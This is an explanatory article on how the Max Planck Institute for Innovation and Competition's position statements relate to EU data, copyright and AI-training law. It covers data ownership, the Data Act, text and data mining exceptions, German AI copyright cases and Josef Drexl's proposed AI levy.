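# The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition in EU AI Regulation: Influence and Criticism

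## The institute and how its statements reach EU lawmakers

The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition is a research institute in Munich that studies intellectual property law, competition law and the economics of innovation. It belongs to the Max Planck Society, Germany's main organisation for basic research. The institute also comments on draft laws, and since 2016 it has published a series of position statements on European Union (EU) rules about data, copyright and digital platforms. It issues these public comments in its own name, and the directors and researchers who wrote them sign them. Several of these EU rules now directly affect developers of artificial intelligence because they govern who can obtain data and who may copy books, articles and images to train a model.

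The institute opened on 1 March 1966 under the legal scholar Eugen Ulmer, according to its *50th anniversary* page. It was then called the Max Planck Institute for Foreign and International Patent, Copyright and Competition Law. The institute also covered tax law from 2002 until 2011, when it split in two. It added an economics department in 2013 and took its present name in 2014, according to its history page, *The Institute*. The same page says the institute wanted economists because they can measure the effects of legal rules.

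Directors lead the institute's departments and set their research. Josef Drexl, a competition lawyer, has been a director since 2002, according to *Rotational Change of Management of the Institute as of 1 January 2024* (2024). Dietmar Harhoff, an economist, has been one since 2013. The post of managing director changes hands every two years, and Harhoff took it over on 1 January 2026, according to the institute's *Newsletter #4 2025* (2025). A third director, the copyright and patent scholar Reto Hilty, signed every statement in the table below up to 2021. The directors wrote about their coming retirement in the *Activity Report 2021–2023*. In December 2025, the Max Planck Society's *Call for Nominations* (2025) sought three new directors to help with the institute's "ongoing re-orientation".

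The Max Planck Society is legally an independent association, but German federal and state governments provide most of its money. Seyfferth (2026), in *Wer bezahlt die Max-Planck-Gesellschaft, und wer bestimmt?*, puts its institutional funding for 2025 at about €2.2 billion. That sum covers the whole society, of which the Munich institute is a small part.

One of the institute's stated aims is to inform legislation. In its *Mission Statement*, it promises to provide research results for policymakers, companies, academics and the public, and to guide legal and economic debate "on an impartial basis". Impartiality here cannot mean neutrality about outcomes, because the institute described the contents of its latest statement on copyright and AI as "clear demands" when presenting it.

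### How an EU law is made

The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts almost all EU laws. Before drafting one, it usually publishes a call for evidence and one or more consultations, which anybody may answer. Officials then write an impact assessment, in which they describe a problem, compare several options, normally including doing nothing, and estimate the effects of each. The Commission publishes the assessment as a staff working document, a background paper that accompanies a policy paper or proposal. Outside advice can probably influence a law most at this stage, because nobody has a text to defend yet.

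Many other organisations also send the Commission their views. In the spring of 2026 it asked for comments on the 2019 Copyright Directive, which, among other things, permits some automated analysis of protected works. The consultation closed on 25 June (Clarke-Williams, *Industry weighs in on EU copyright reform*, 2026), the same date as the institute's statement. The Authors' Rights Initiative, a German alliance of authors' and performers' organisations, counted 432 responding organisations in its *Report on the review of the 2019 EU rules on copyright* (2026). The Commission then opened a narrower consultation for copyright holders and providers of generative AI, with a deadline of 3 November (The Brussels Times, *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation*, 2026).

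Once the Commission adopts a proposal, the text goes to the elected European Parliament and to the Council, which is made up of ministers from the member states. In Parliament, a committee prepares amendments under a lead member, the rapporteur. In the Council, national officials go through the draft article by article. Negotiators from both bodies then meet with the Commission, mostly behind closed doors, until they agree on a common text, and Parliament and the Council each vote on it.

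Lawmakers can use a position statement to draft amendments, particularly if it contains replacement wording. The institute took this approach to copyright reform. In the year after the Commission presented its reform package on 14 September 2016, the institute published comments on every proposal in it, part by part, often with alternatives. It also published answers to questions from member states, which it filed with its chapter on online platforms (project page, *Modernisation of European Copyright Rules*, 2017).

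The steps after adoption depend on the type of law. A regulation binds people and companies directly from a fixed date, while a directive requires each member state to pass or amend its own legislation. A national parliament can therefore still follow advice on a directive that EU lawmakers did not. The Commission may also write implementing rules and guidelines, and courts and authorities have to interpret unclear passages.

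The Commission must review most major EU laws after some years. The review of the Copyright Directive, for example, could not begin before 7 June 2026. A review can lead to a new proposal, which restarts the legislative process, so advice that came too late for one law may still be in time for its successor.

### The statements

Seven position statements matter for the laws on data, copyright and digital markets. The institute lists the first six, with their dates and signatories, in its *Max Planck Institute for Innovation & Competition Research Paper Series (SSRN)*, a catalogue of its working papers.

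| Date | Subject | Point in the law-making process |
|---|---|---|
| 16 August 2016 | Data ownership and access to data | General debate, before any proposal |
| 26 April 2017 | The European data economy | Answer to a Commission consultation |
| 2017, in parts | Copyright reform | Parliament and Council considering the proposals of September 2016 |
| 9 April 2021 | AI and intellectual property law | General debate |
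| 25 May 2022 | Data Act | Three months after the Commission's proposal |
| 2 May 2023 | Digital Markets Act (DMA) | The day the main rules began to apply |
| 25 June 2026 | Copyright and AI | Answer to a Commission consultation |

The Data Act, a 2023 EU regulation, gives users of connected devices access to the data those devices generate. The DMA, adopted in 2022, sets rules of conduct for the largest digital platforms, called gatekeepers. None of the seven statements is about the AI Act, the 2024 regulation on AI systems and general-purpose AI models. The 2021 statement, published twelve days before the Commission proposed that law, dealt with intellectual property.

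The statements vary in length and authorship. The one on the Data Act runs to 124 pages and has nine signatories, while the one on AI and intellectual property has twelve. Hilty and his colleague Valentina Moscon signed the collected copyright statement, and Hilty and Heiko Richter signed its chapter on text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text, images or data. Drexl signed five of the first six statements. Harhoff, the director who heads the economics department, signed none of them, although he did sign a statement in February 2024 on patents essential to technical standards. The institute's advice on data, copyright and platforms up to 2023 therefore came without his signature, even though the institute presents the combination of law and economics as its particular strength.

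### Statements of the institute and work of its members

The same catalogue contains far more papers by individual researchers. These carry the institute's name on the cover because they belong to its series, so a hurried reader could easily mistake one for the institute's official view. The title is the best guide, since the institute normally labels its collective comments as position statements.

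Readers are most likely to mistake a personal opinion for the institute's position when the author is a director. In 2018 Drexl completed *Data Access and Control in the Era of Connected Devices*, a study for BEUC, an umbrella organisation that represents national consumer groups in Brussels. The study covers devices such as cars, household machines and wearables. Drexl explains on the first page that he signed the contract on his own behalf. He writes that the study reflects only his personal opinion and cannot be attributed to the institute or anyone else who works there.

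Because of that disclaimer, a Commission document's citation of the study counts towards the influence of Drexl and BEUC, not that of the institute. However, Drexl had co-signed the institute's data statements of 2016 and 2017, and he took the same general line in the study. He opposed a data producer's right, an exclusive right in non-personal machine-generated data that the Commission had floated in January 2017. He supported data access rights, which let people obtain and use data that somebody else holds. BEUC therefore cannot count as a wholly separate voice when it repeats the study's arguments, because one of the institute's directors wrote the study for it.

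Drexl (2026) set out his own views on generative AI and authors' incomes in *EU Copyright Reform* on 12 May, about six weeks before the institute issued its statement on the subject. He has also proposed an AI levy, which providers of generative AI would pay and authors would receive whether or not a provider had used their works. The Max Planck Society presents the levy as Drexl's proposal in *How journalism can survive in the age of AI*. Whether the institute also supports such a measure depends on the wording of its own statement.

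### Independence and outside work

The institute calls itself an independent research institution. Of the documented facts, the BEUC contract bears most directly on that description, because BEUC had an interest in the outcome and the institute was advising on the same question. A critic could fairly ask whether a director can keep the two roles apart. However, the institute had already opposed ownership rights in data in August 2016, months before the Commission published the paper to which Drexl's study responds, which suggests that BEUC did not shape the institute's position.

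Other outside links seem to have little to do with EU digital law. Harhoff joined the Innovation Council of the VDI, the association of German engineers, in April 2026, and the council has since published recommendations on medical technology. The institute's December 2025 newsletter mentions a €10,000 grant from the Fritz Thyssen Foundation to digitise old German patent records and a €15,000 grant from the Joachim Herz Stiftung for a junior researcher who works on pharmaceutical research and development. The institute and Drexl disclosed these facts themselves, and none of the facts shows that money or an outside post changed a position statement.

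### Four tests of influence

The institute has made large claims about the influence of its advice. On its project page *Data Access Rights and the EU Data Act*, it writes of "having successfully opposed" the data producer's right and suggests that the access right for device users in the Data Act could count as "the fruit of the Institute's endeavors". Patrick Cramer, president of the Max Planck Society, was more modest when the institute opened its new building in October 2025. According to the society's report *Innovation Research in the very heart of Munich* (2025), he said that research offers guidance for the political process, "a process we can never replace, only accompany".

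Four questions help to decide between these descriptions in a particular case:

1. Did the advice come before the decision?
2. Did an EU body cite it?
3. Does the final text match it?
4. Did others press for the same result?

Timing is the easiest to check, provided one specifies which decision a statement might have influenced. The DMA statement of May 2023 could not have changed a law that Parliament and Council had adopted the year before, though it could still affect how the Commission applied it. Early advice does not guarantee influence either, as the Commission floated its data producer's right five months after the institute's first statement on data ownership.

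A citation alone is weak evidence that the institute influenced the Commission. Officials cite outside work for many reasons, such as to support a fact, borrow a definition or record objections raised in a consultation. They could cite the institute as an opponent of a new right and still recommend that right in the same document. The passage around the footnote is better evidence, as is whether the Commission went on to choose the option the institute preferred. A missing citation also proves little, because EU laws do not list the scholarship behind them and members of Parliament can copy an idea into an amendment without naming its author.

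Judging a match between the institute's advice and a law requires comparing three texts: the Commission's proposal, the advice and the law as adopted. If the institute praised an article that was already in the proposal and the article survived, its support may have helped, but it did not supply the idea. A change from the proposal in the direction the institute recommended is better evidence of influence. Partial matches are common and can hide serious disagreement. The institute, for example, connects the Data Act with its own efforts but on the same page calls its overall evaluation of the Act "rather mixed".

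The presence of other advocates often makes it impossible to assign credit. A single call for evidence drew responses from 432 organisations, so almost any broad demand will have had several sponsors, some with far more money and staff in Brussels than a research institute. An unusual detail is stronger evidence of influence than a general direction. If the institute alone had proposed a particular exception or form of words that then appeared in the law, coincidence would be a poor explanation. Where publishers, consumer groups or manufacturers had asked for the same thing, the record can show at most that the institute was one contributor among several.

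## Data ownership and the Data Act

The institute's boldest claim of influence concerns the data producer's right, which never became law. The Commission outlined this right in January 2017. It would have belonged to the owner or long-term user of a machine and covered the data the machine generates, such as a tractor's engine readings. The Commission offered the idea for discussion alongside several others, including model contracts and paid access for third parties.

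The European Commission's staff working document *free flow of data and emerging issues of the European data economy* (2017) described two forms the right might take. The stronger form was a property right. Its holder could license the data, stop anyone else from using them and claim damages, even from someone with whom the holder had no contract. The weaker form, modelled on EU trade secret law, would protect whoever lawfully held the data only against misappropriation. Both forms would cover the recorded code but not the information in it, so a competitor could still take its own measurements.

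The officials did not settle who should own the data. They considered giving the manufacturer and the operator a joint right, because the manufacturer invests in developing a machine with sensors and the operator pays to buy or lease it. The officials also thought manufacturers, public bodies and publicly funded scientists might need exceptions.

### The case for ownership

The legal scholar Herbert Zech argued that ownership would make data easier to trade. A contract binds only the people who sign it, so if a company sells its sensor data and the customer passes on a copy, the company may have no claim against the recipient. A cautious company therefore keeps its data to itself. A property right would apply to everyone who obtained the data, so companies could show it to potential buyers with less risk, and buyers would know whose permission they needed.

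Karl-Heinz Fezer, another German legal scholar, was more concerned with who profits. People generate data whenever they drive, shop or search online, and companies earn money from these data. Fezer wanted the law to treat the data as the property of the people who generate them and to give those people a fair share of the proceeds. He also proposed an agency to represent citizens, since they would have little bargaining power on their own. His plan went further than the Commission's because it included personal data.

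Copa-Cogeca, which represents European farmers and agricultural cooperatives, also wanted rules to protect "farmers' ownership and control of farm data as much as possible". Commission officials quoted this demand and agreed that farmers were in a weak position, because a few large companies supply them, buy from them and hold much of the data.

### The institute's reply

The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition rejected data ownership in its statements of August 2016 and April 2017, then condensed its reasoning into ten questions and answers in August 2017. *Arguments Against Data Ownership* mainly argued that manufacturers already control the data in practice, because they design the device, can lock it technically and can decide by contract who receives the data and at what price. The institute considered this a sufficient basis for data markets. It added that none of the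 studies for the Commission had found a market failure that would justify a new right.

The institute also disputed the comparison of data with oil. Many people can use the same data at once without using them up, so an exclusive right would restrict uses that take nothing away from the owner. The institute called it "highly speculative" to assume that ownership would encourage companies to generate more data.

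It objected to the argument about trade because a buyer would have to check both who controls the data and whether that company is entitled to pass them on. It also objected to the idea of sharing the proceeds with individuals, because most people readily consent to whatever a digital service asks. They would probably sign away ownership just as readily, which could make large social networks and search engines even stronger.

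Suppose a farmer owns a tractor, a harvester and a sprayer from three makers, and wants an independent adviser to combine their data and work out how much fertiliser each field needs. The data sit on the makers' servers. If the law made the makers owners, each could refuse to share the data, and could also take action against an adviser who had obtained them some other way. If the law made the farmer the owner, the farmer could forbid others to use the data but would still not have a copy, because a right to exclude others does not give access to the makers' servers. The makers could also demand the ownership right as a condition of sale, and the Commission's officials expected that companies with more bargaining power might end up with it. Under joint ownership, the adviser would need permission from everyone involved.

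An access right deals with the problem more directly because it obliges each maker to hand over the data, regardless of who owns it. The institute therefore wanted access rules for particular sectors in which companies could not obtain data they needed.

However, if manufacturers' control is a good enough basis for a data market, as the institute argues, the farmer should be able to get the data by contract, without an access right. The officials doubted that the existing market was balanced and efficient, and warned that merely protecting whoever held the data could entrench market failures. The two parts of the institute's position are consistent only if manufacturers' control works well in most sectors and fails in some, which requires evidence from each sector.

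### How the idea ended

The Commission's officials knew the institute's objections when they wrote the staff working document. In footnote 150, they named Zech and another scholar, M. Becker, as supporters of the right, and listed those who advised against it: the institute (citing page 12 of its 2016 statement), the economist Wolfgang Kerber, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the competition lawyer Daniel Zimmer, and Plattform Industrie 4.0, a German network of government, industry, trade unions and researchers. In footnote 163, they named the institute among those who supported wider access to commercial data, "at least in principle". They also cited one of Drexl's own papers in footnotes 176 and 180.

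These citations show that officials had read and understood the institute's advice, yet the officials still devoted about three pages to how the right might work.

By the institute's account, the vast majority of the 380 submissions to the consultation opposed new regulation, and ownership-like rights in particular. In September 2017 the Commission proposed a regulation on the free flow of non-personal data, which dealt with national rules on where companies must store data and contained no ownership right. In April 2018, in a communication on a common European data space, the Commission reported that stakeholders did not favour a new kind of data ownership and thought the main question was how to organise access, and the idea of an ownership right did not return.

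The institute's claim to have "successfully opposed" the right is accurate in that it argued against the right early and its side won. Its first statement also came three months before Zimmer's newspaper article. But in 2018 the Commission credited stakeholders in general, and firms that the right would have affected were probably harder to ignore than a research institute. The opponents also differed among themselves. Kerber seemed to favour purely defensive rights, according to the staff working document, and many firms wanted no legislation at all.

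That last difference became important once the Commission turned to data access. The Federation of German Industries (BDI) warned in *Public consultation on the EU Data Act* (2021) that access rights would be very difficult to define with legal certainty, and pointed out that the debate about ownership had run into the same problem. Industry had helped the institute's cause in 2017, but it often opposed the institute on access rights.

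### The access right in the Data Act

The Commission proposed the Data Act (*Regulation on harmonised rules on fair access to and use of data*) on 23 February 2022. It argued in the explanatory memorandum that most data went unused or benefited relatively few large companies. Parliament and Council adopted the law in December 2023, and its main rules have applied since 12 September 2025.

Article 4 lets users of a connected device demand the data it generates, free of charge. Article 5 lets them have it sent to someone else. The farmer can now instruct all three makers to send the adviser the data, and the adviser may have to pay them reasonable compensation. Neither farmer nor adviser may use the data to develop a competing machine, and the law does not cover conclusions a maker has drawn from the data through its own analysis.

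The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition has some grounds to claim credit for this right, because it had called for access instead of ownership since 2016, as Drexl also did in his BEUC study. But participants at a Commission conference in October 2016 also thought access was more important than ownership, and EU law already required car manufacturers to share repair information and banks to share certain account data. The staff working document mentions all of this.

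The law's design also differs from what the institute wanted in 2017, which was access rules for individual sectors. It considered abstract rules for every data-related context "unthinkable". The Data Act is less general than that, since its access right covers only connected devices, but it treats tractors, cars and washing machines alike. The institute can fairly claim that it was right to call for access rules, but the cross-sector model came from the Commission.

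Some scholars doubt whether the EU abandoned data ownership completely. Under the Data Act, a manufacturer may use non-personal data from a device only if it has a contract with the user. Before, anyone who had such data could generally use it without asking. Hennemann, Ebner and Karsten (2023), in *The Data Act Proposal*, concluded that the contract requirement tends to attribute the data to the user, although it does not create an absolute right. They reported a heated debate about whether the law could lead to something like intellectual property. The final text kept the requirement, so the institute's success in opposing data ownership is a little less clear-cut.

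### What happened to the recommendations of 2022

In *Position Statement of the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition*, Drexl, Weber and colleagues (2022) commented on every part of the Commission's proposal and recommended amendments. Three of the signatories explained its points about intellectual property in *A Closer Insight into Copyright related Issues in the Position Statement*, published by Wolters Kluwer. The table compares four of these points with the two versions of the law.

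| Subject | Institute, May 2022 | Proposal, February 2022 | Final law, December 2023 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database right | Exclude the right where it conflicts with access, and improve the wording | Article 35: the right does not apply to databases containing data from connected devices | Article 43: the right does not apply when data come from a connected product that the Act covers | Partly adopted |
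| Technical locks | State that locks must not prevent interoperability | Article 11: locks must not hinder users from sharing data | Article 11: locks must also not hinder users' own access or discriminate between recipients; no express rule on interoperability | Partly adopted |
| Copyright | Address possible conflicts between copyright and access | No rule | Article 1(8) leaves copyright intact; a recital excludes content that users record or play | Partly adopted |
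| Software interfaces | Deal with copyright and patents that could block access through an interface | Article 28: interfaces need a sufficient description | Article 33: the same, with no rule on copyright or patents | Ignored |

Since 1996, the EU's database right has protected databases that took substantial investment to make. A tractor maker could argue that its collection of sensor data is such a database and use the right to stop a farmer from extracting the data. The institute agreed that the law had to prevent this but saw "room for optimising" the Commission's text.

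Parliament and Council rewrote the clause, linking it to products within the scope of the Act and removing an introductory passage about its purpose. The result is broader than the exclusion the institute had endorsed, because it does not depend on an actual conflict with a user's access right.

The change is weak evidence of the institute's influence. The exclusion was already in the proposal, and Kluwer Copyright Blog's *A vanishing right* (2022) noted that the Commission had published a 230-page supporting study with it. Others had also asked for better wording. Nine days before the institute's statement, Derclaye, van Eechoud and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion of the European Copyright Society on selected aspects*, welcomed the clause's aim but called its drafting flawed and warned that national laws could diverge further. A European Parliament study (2022) published in the same month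 also listed the database right among the matters that needed action.

The recommendation on interfaces is a clearer case. An application programming interface (API) lets one computer system request data from another. If a company holds copyright or patents in the interface, it could use them to make access difficult even where the law requires it to share the data. The institute wanted lawmakers to anticipate this conflict in the Data Act and suggested also narrowing the protection of APIs in later legislation. The final article contains more detail about how to transmit data but leaves the conflict unresolved.

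### The institute's verdict and data for AI

The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition has a mixed view of the Data Act because it doubts that the law will deliver what it promises. Its main complaint is that the Act does too little about access to data for AI development, which the institute calls the most important challenge in the debate.

The Data Act's access right lets individual users request data from their own devices. This suits a repair shop that needs the data of one broken tractor, but a company training a model to recognise crop disease needs data from thousands of tractors. The manufacturer has these data in one place, but the company has no right to request them directly and would have to persuade thousands of farmers to make individual requests. In its 2022 statement, as quoted in *A Closer Insight*, the institute argued that access through individual users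 was not enough for machine learning.

Lawmakers did not change this basic design. They mention in a recital that intermediaries could pool data from many users for machine learning, provided the users remain in control, but the recital gives no right to the data a manufacturer has collected. Other scholars had similar doubts about the law as a whole. Kerber (2022), in *Governance of IoT data*, started from the exclusive control that manufacturers gain through the technical design of their devices and argued that the law would not achieve its objectives. Hennemann and colleagues reported widespread uncertainty about whether users would exercise their rights.

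The complaint is persuasive, but an obligation to share collected data would have been a much greater intervention. In its short description of the problem, the institute does not settle who should pay the makers or how to protect their secrets.

### Manufacturers' objections

Manufacturers and their allies thought the Commission's proposal, which the institute had welcomed in principle, already went too far. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, wanted the law to specify how recipients must keep trade secrets confidential and who would be liable if a third party disclosed them unlawfully. In *Data Act proposal*, the Brussels think tank ECIPE raised broader concerns about contractual freedom, incentives to innovate, and the effect of a single set of rules on the machinery and car industries.

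In 2017 the institute argued in *Arguments Against Data Ownership* that companies could protect their investment in data through contracts and technical barriers. It also expected national laws implementing the EU's Trade Secrets Directive to deal with some specific concerns. This argument works better against data ownership than in defence of the Data Act, because the Act's access right reduces the control that the argument relies on. In 2022 the institute still considered technical protection by data holders generally appropriate, as long as it did not obstruct access or interoperability. This gives manufacturers some reassurance about intruders but does not answer Bitkom's question about a recipient who obtains a secret lawfully and then leaks it.

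Parliament and Council gave manufacturers more protection than the Commission had proposed. Under the final law, the parties must agree on confidentiality measures, and a manufacturer can withhold the data or suspend sharing if the user does not agree to them or breaks them. In exceptional cases, it can refuse a request if it shows that disclosure would very probably cause it serious economic damage despite such measures. It must notify the competent authority, and the user can challenge the refusal.

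### The Digital Omnibus

Lawmakers are now considering further changes to the Data Act under the Digital Omnibus, a package the Commission presented in November 2025 to reduce the cost of complying with EU digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) puts the intended savings at €5 billion by 2029. The proposal would give manufacturers another ground for refusing access: a high risk that trade secrets would reach companies in, or controlled from, countries with weaker legal protection.

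The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) lists the protection of trade secrets among the position's main aims. Austria had rejected an earlier compromise text that month because it lacked clear rules for data requests involving trade secrets (APA-OTS, *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht*, 2026). The Austrian government also wanted to make it easier to use non-personal product data for AI, which is close to the institute's complaint.

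None of this is law yet. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and must then negotiate with the Council (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The Council's text would expressly allow companies to develop AI with personal data on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. This would help developers that already have data or can obtain them, but it would not oblige a tractor maker to share the data on its servers.

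## Text and data mining and payment for AI training

Copyright law affects text and data mining because a computer usually has to copy works before it can analyse them. Suppose a medical researcher wants to search 50,000 journal articles for links between a drug and a side effect. The articles come from several publishers in different file formats, so the researcher first converts them into one format, which copies each one. EU law lets rightsholders control almost any copy, and its exception for temporary copies rarely helps because the researcher usually needs to keep the files. If the articles are in a protected database, extracting a substantial part of it may also infringe the database right.

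In September 2016 the Commission proposed an exception for research organisations only. They had to be non-profit or pursue a recognised public interest, and they needed lawful access to the works, for example through a subscription. A newspaper or a start-up with the same subscription would still have needed permission to mine.

### The institute's alternative

In the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Position Statement on the Proposed Modernisation of European Copyright Rules*, Reto Hilty and Heiko Richter welcomed the idea of an exception for text and data mining but objected to its limits. Under their alternative, anyone with lawful access to a work could mine it and make the necessary copies, for profit or not, and contracts could not remove this permission.

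They compared mining with reading. Someone who buys a book needs no further consent to read it and notice connections, and they argued that automated analysis is the normal way to use digital texts. They cited as a precedent EU software law, which lets a program's lawful user make the copies needed to run it and study how it works.

They also thought a narrow exception could leave companies worse off than no exception at all. If the law expressly allowed only research organisations to mine, courts might conclude that everyone else needed a separate licence. A company whose subscription did not mention mining might have to pay again to analyse articles it could already read. European firms would be at a disadvantage against competitors elsewhere, and courts would have to decide which research served the public interest.

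Hilty and Richter expected publishers to keep some income from mining. Converting thousands of files is tedious, so many customers would pay the publisher to do it, and the publisher could charge commercial customers more. A third party could not use the exception to sell a competing service, because it covered only copies made by people who did the mining themselves. Publishers could still have lost some licensing income, because a company with good engineers could convert the files itself and pay nothing extra.

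The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition also wanted to help research organisations that could not afford subscriptions. Under its proposal, publishers that sell mainly to researchers would have had to supply these organisations with datasets suitable only for mining, for a reasonable payment.

### What lawmakers adopted in 2019

The Copyright Directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining. Article 3 covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions such as libraries and museums. Article 4 covers everyone else, but a rightsholder can opt out. For works on the internet, the opt-out must be machine-readable.

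| Question | Commission, 2016 | Institute, 2017 | Directive, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may mine? | Research organisations with lawful access | Anyone with lawful access | Anyone with lawful access |
| Can a rightsholder refuse? | No | No | Not under Article 3; yes under Article 4 |
| Can a contract forbid mining? | No | No | Not under Article 3; yes under Article 4 |
| Must publishers supply datasets? | No | Yes, to research organisations without access, for payment | No |
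| May researchers keep copies to verify results? | No rule | Yes, if verification requires it | Yes, under Article 3 |

Lawmakers followed the institute's advice on who may mine but rejected its main principle. Hilty and Richter held that rightsholders who gave people access to a work had no further say over mining. Article 4 gives rightsholders that say unless the miner qualifies under Article 3. The rule on keeping copies is closer to the institute's advice, although the institute also wanted every member state to have storage facilities open to all EU citizens for checking results.

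The institute may have had some influence, since it published its advice before the Council and Parliament each added a second, optional exception to their versions in 2018, which negotiators later made mandatory. But research libraries, universities and technology companies were also campaigning for broader mining rights, and the institute was not the first to suggest them. Hilty and Richter cited the German legal scholar Haimo Schack, who had favoured a wider rule in 2016. The opt-out, the most distinctive feature of Article 4, goes against the institute's advice.

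In its 2021 statement on AI and intellectual property, the institute still found that the text and data mining exceptions were not flexible enough for AI. It published the statement more than a year and a half before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Authors and publishers have since complained that the exceptions let AI developers do too much.

### Does mining include training generative AI?

In its *Call for Evidence on EU Copyright Rules* (2026), the German authors' alliance Initiative Urheberrecht (Authors' Rights Initiative) argues that lawmakers meant the text and data mining exceptions for extracting patterns and information. A medical researcher who mines 50,000 articles for a finding about a drug doesn't replace any of those articles. But a developer who trains an image generator on illustrations has a product that makes more illustrations, and its customers may be the people who used to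 hire the illustrators.

The alliance reports that this is already happening to translators. Developers trained machine translation on professional translations without paying for them, and many translators now correct machine output at much lower rates. Translators also have no practical way to opt out, because they depend on their publishers to do it. German film authors have a similar problem because the law transfers their rights to producers.

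The alliance relies on a 2024 study it commissioned from the legal scholar Tim Dornis and the computer scientist Sebastian Stober. They argued that mining extracts the information in a work, while generative training also uses the way an author expressed it, which is what copyright protects. They also argued that models can retain parts of their training material. A study published by the European Parliament (2025) likewise found a "legal mismatch" between AI training and the exceptions.

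Software that writes articles poses a serious challenge to the institute's comparison of mining with reading. Hilty and Richter justified free mining by the new knowledge it produces, citing examples from areas such as medical research, journalism and market research. They did not consider software of this kind. Human readers also become writers and compete with those they have read, but none can do so at anything like the scale of a large model.

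The directive's wording favours developers. It defines mining as any automated technique for analysing digital text and data to generate information, including but "not limited to" patterns. On 3 November 2026, Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, concluded that the mining exception generally covers the training of large language models (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026).

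In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, Szpunar (2026) also considered the three-step test, under which an exception must apply to a special case and must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably prejudice rightsholders. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, an academic analysis of the same case, had argued that AI output that replaces original works is relevant to this test. Szpunar found that the test did not call for a narrower reading of the exception.

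His opinion does not bind the court, which has yet to rule. He called some of his views on training provisional. He advised the judges not to answer the questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained its Gemini models on the Hungarian claimant's articles. The court could therefore decide the case without settling whether the exception covers training.

### The German cases

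The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit association, for downloading one of his photos in 2021. LAION was building a dataset of 5.85 billion pairs of images and descriptions, which developers later used to train image generators. LAION checked whether each image matched its description, then recorded the description and the image's web address in the dataset, but not the image itself.

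A Hamburg court ruled against Kneschke in 2024 under the research exception. He lost his appeal in December 2025, when the higher court held that the general exception also applied. The picture agency that displayed his photo had prohibited automated access in its terms of use, but the judges ruled that this was not a machine-readable opt-out by the standards of 2021. Initiative Urheberrecht fears that companies could use such rulings to evade the opt-out. A non-profit association could collect works under the research exception, which has no opt-out, and then give the dataset to commercial developers.

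The institute's 2017 draft would probably not have helped Kneschke, because it gave rightsholders no opt-out and made contractual bans on mining unenforceable. It did bar miners from leaving their copies with third parties. That would have prevented the most obvious form of evasion, but perhaps not that of LAION, which passed on links and descriptions.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a reproduction and said the court might have to refer open questions to the EU's Court of Justice, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. The German court will announce its decision on 17 December (Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training*, 2026).

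Judges in Munich have been stricter with AI companies. In November 2025 they ruled for the music collecting society GEMA against OpenAI, because users could get song lyrics out of OpenAI's model. In 2026 GEMA also won against the music generator Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reported that the court found Suno had no lawful access to the songs because it had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions.

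Initiative Urheberrecht contrasts the OpenAI ruling with the Hamburg judgments as evidence that national courts disagree. The courts do partly disagree, but the facts of the cases also differ. LAION downloaded pictures to build a dataset, while the Munich cases also concerned works that users could get back out of a finished model.

### Drexl's AI levy

Josef Drexl doubts that victories like GEMA's will help authors much. Copyright prevents imitation, such as reprinting a journalist's article without permission, but it allows substitution, where a rival wins readers by writing a new article on the same subject. Generative AI competes mostly by substitution. As the Max Planck Society summarises his argument, an AI article can displace journalists without taking a single sentence from their work.

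Readers normally benefit when AI output substitutes for human works, so Drexl needs a reason to make AI companies pay for that substitution. His first reason is that developers need human works, because models trained on too much AI output make more errors and may eventually collapse. His second is that democracy needs journalists and artists. The first reason alone would not justify paying all authors, since developers could buy the new material they need. It becomes stronger if each developer waits for its competitors to support the authors they all depend on.

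Drexl describes three levels of regulation. Lawmakers could improve the existing system, create a new "right to AI exploitation", or give authors a "right to fair compensation" that does not depend on the use of any particular work. He prefers the last option, the AI levy.

In *KI-Nutzung und Kreative*, the slides for a talk on 14 November 2025, Drexl (2025) explained why he found other solutions inadequate. One is the extended collective licence, which lets a collecting society license even works by authors who have not joined it. The money would go to whoever holds the rights, often a publisher, and publishers increasingly use AI themselves. Another would permit AI training in return for a payment to authors. But a company that trained its model in the United States might owe nothing in Germany, because copyright law applies country by country.

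The levy avoids this problem because companies would owe it for making AI output available in a country, wherever they had trained the model. Commercial providers and operators of AI systems would pay a share of their revenue to collecting societies, which would pass it on to authors. Publishers would get no share, and authors could not transfer their right to payment to them. In return, Drexl would add an exception that allows AI development, at least where the output does not reproduce a work.

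One option in the slides is for a collecting society to add a percentage to an author's normal payments during the five years after publication. With a 10 per cent surcharge, a journalist who was paid €1,000 for a work in that period would receive another €100. This is simple to administer, and nobody would need to trace which works a developer had used, but it favours authors who already do well from collecting societies. An illustrator who receives little from her society would get little from the levy, even if she had lost most of her commissions to AI.

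The EU would have to change its rules on collecting societies as well as copyright law, because societies currently distribute money according to the use of works. Drexl also wants societies to be able to spend part of the income on training for authors.

For journalism, he suggests a separate levy on households, modelled on the German broadcasting fee. Voters would decide each year which press publishers receive the money. To qualify, publishers would have to meet quality standards and devote a minimum share of their spending to journalists. The idea is not new, and no one has yet tried to implement it, according to heise's *Legal scholars*.

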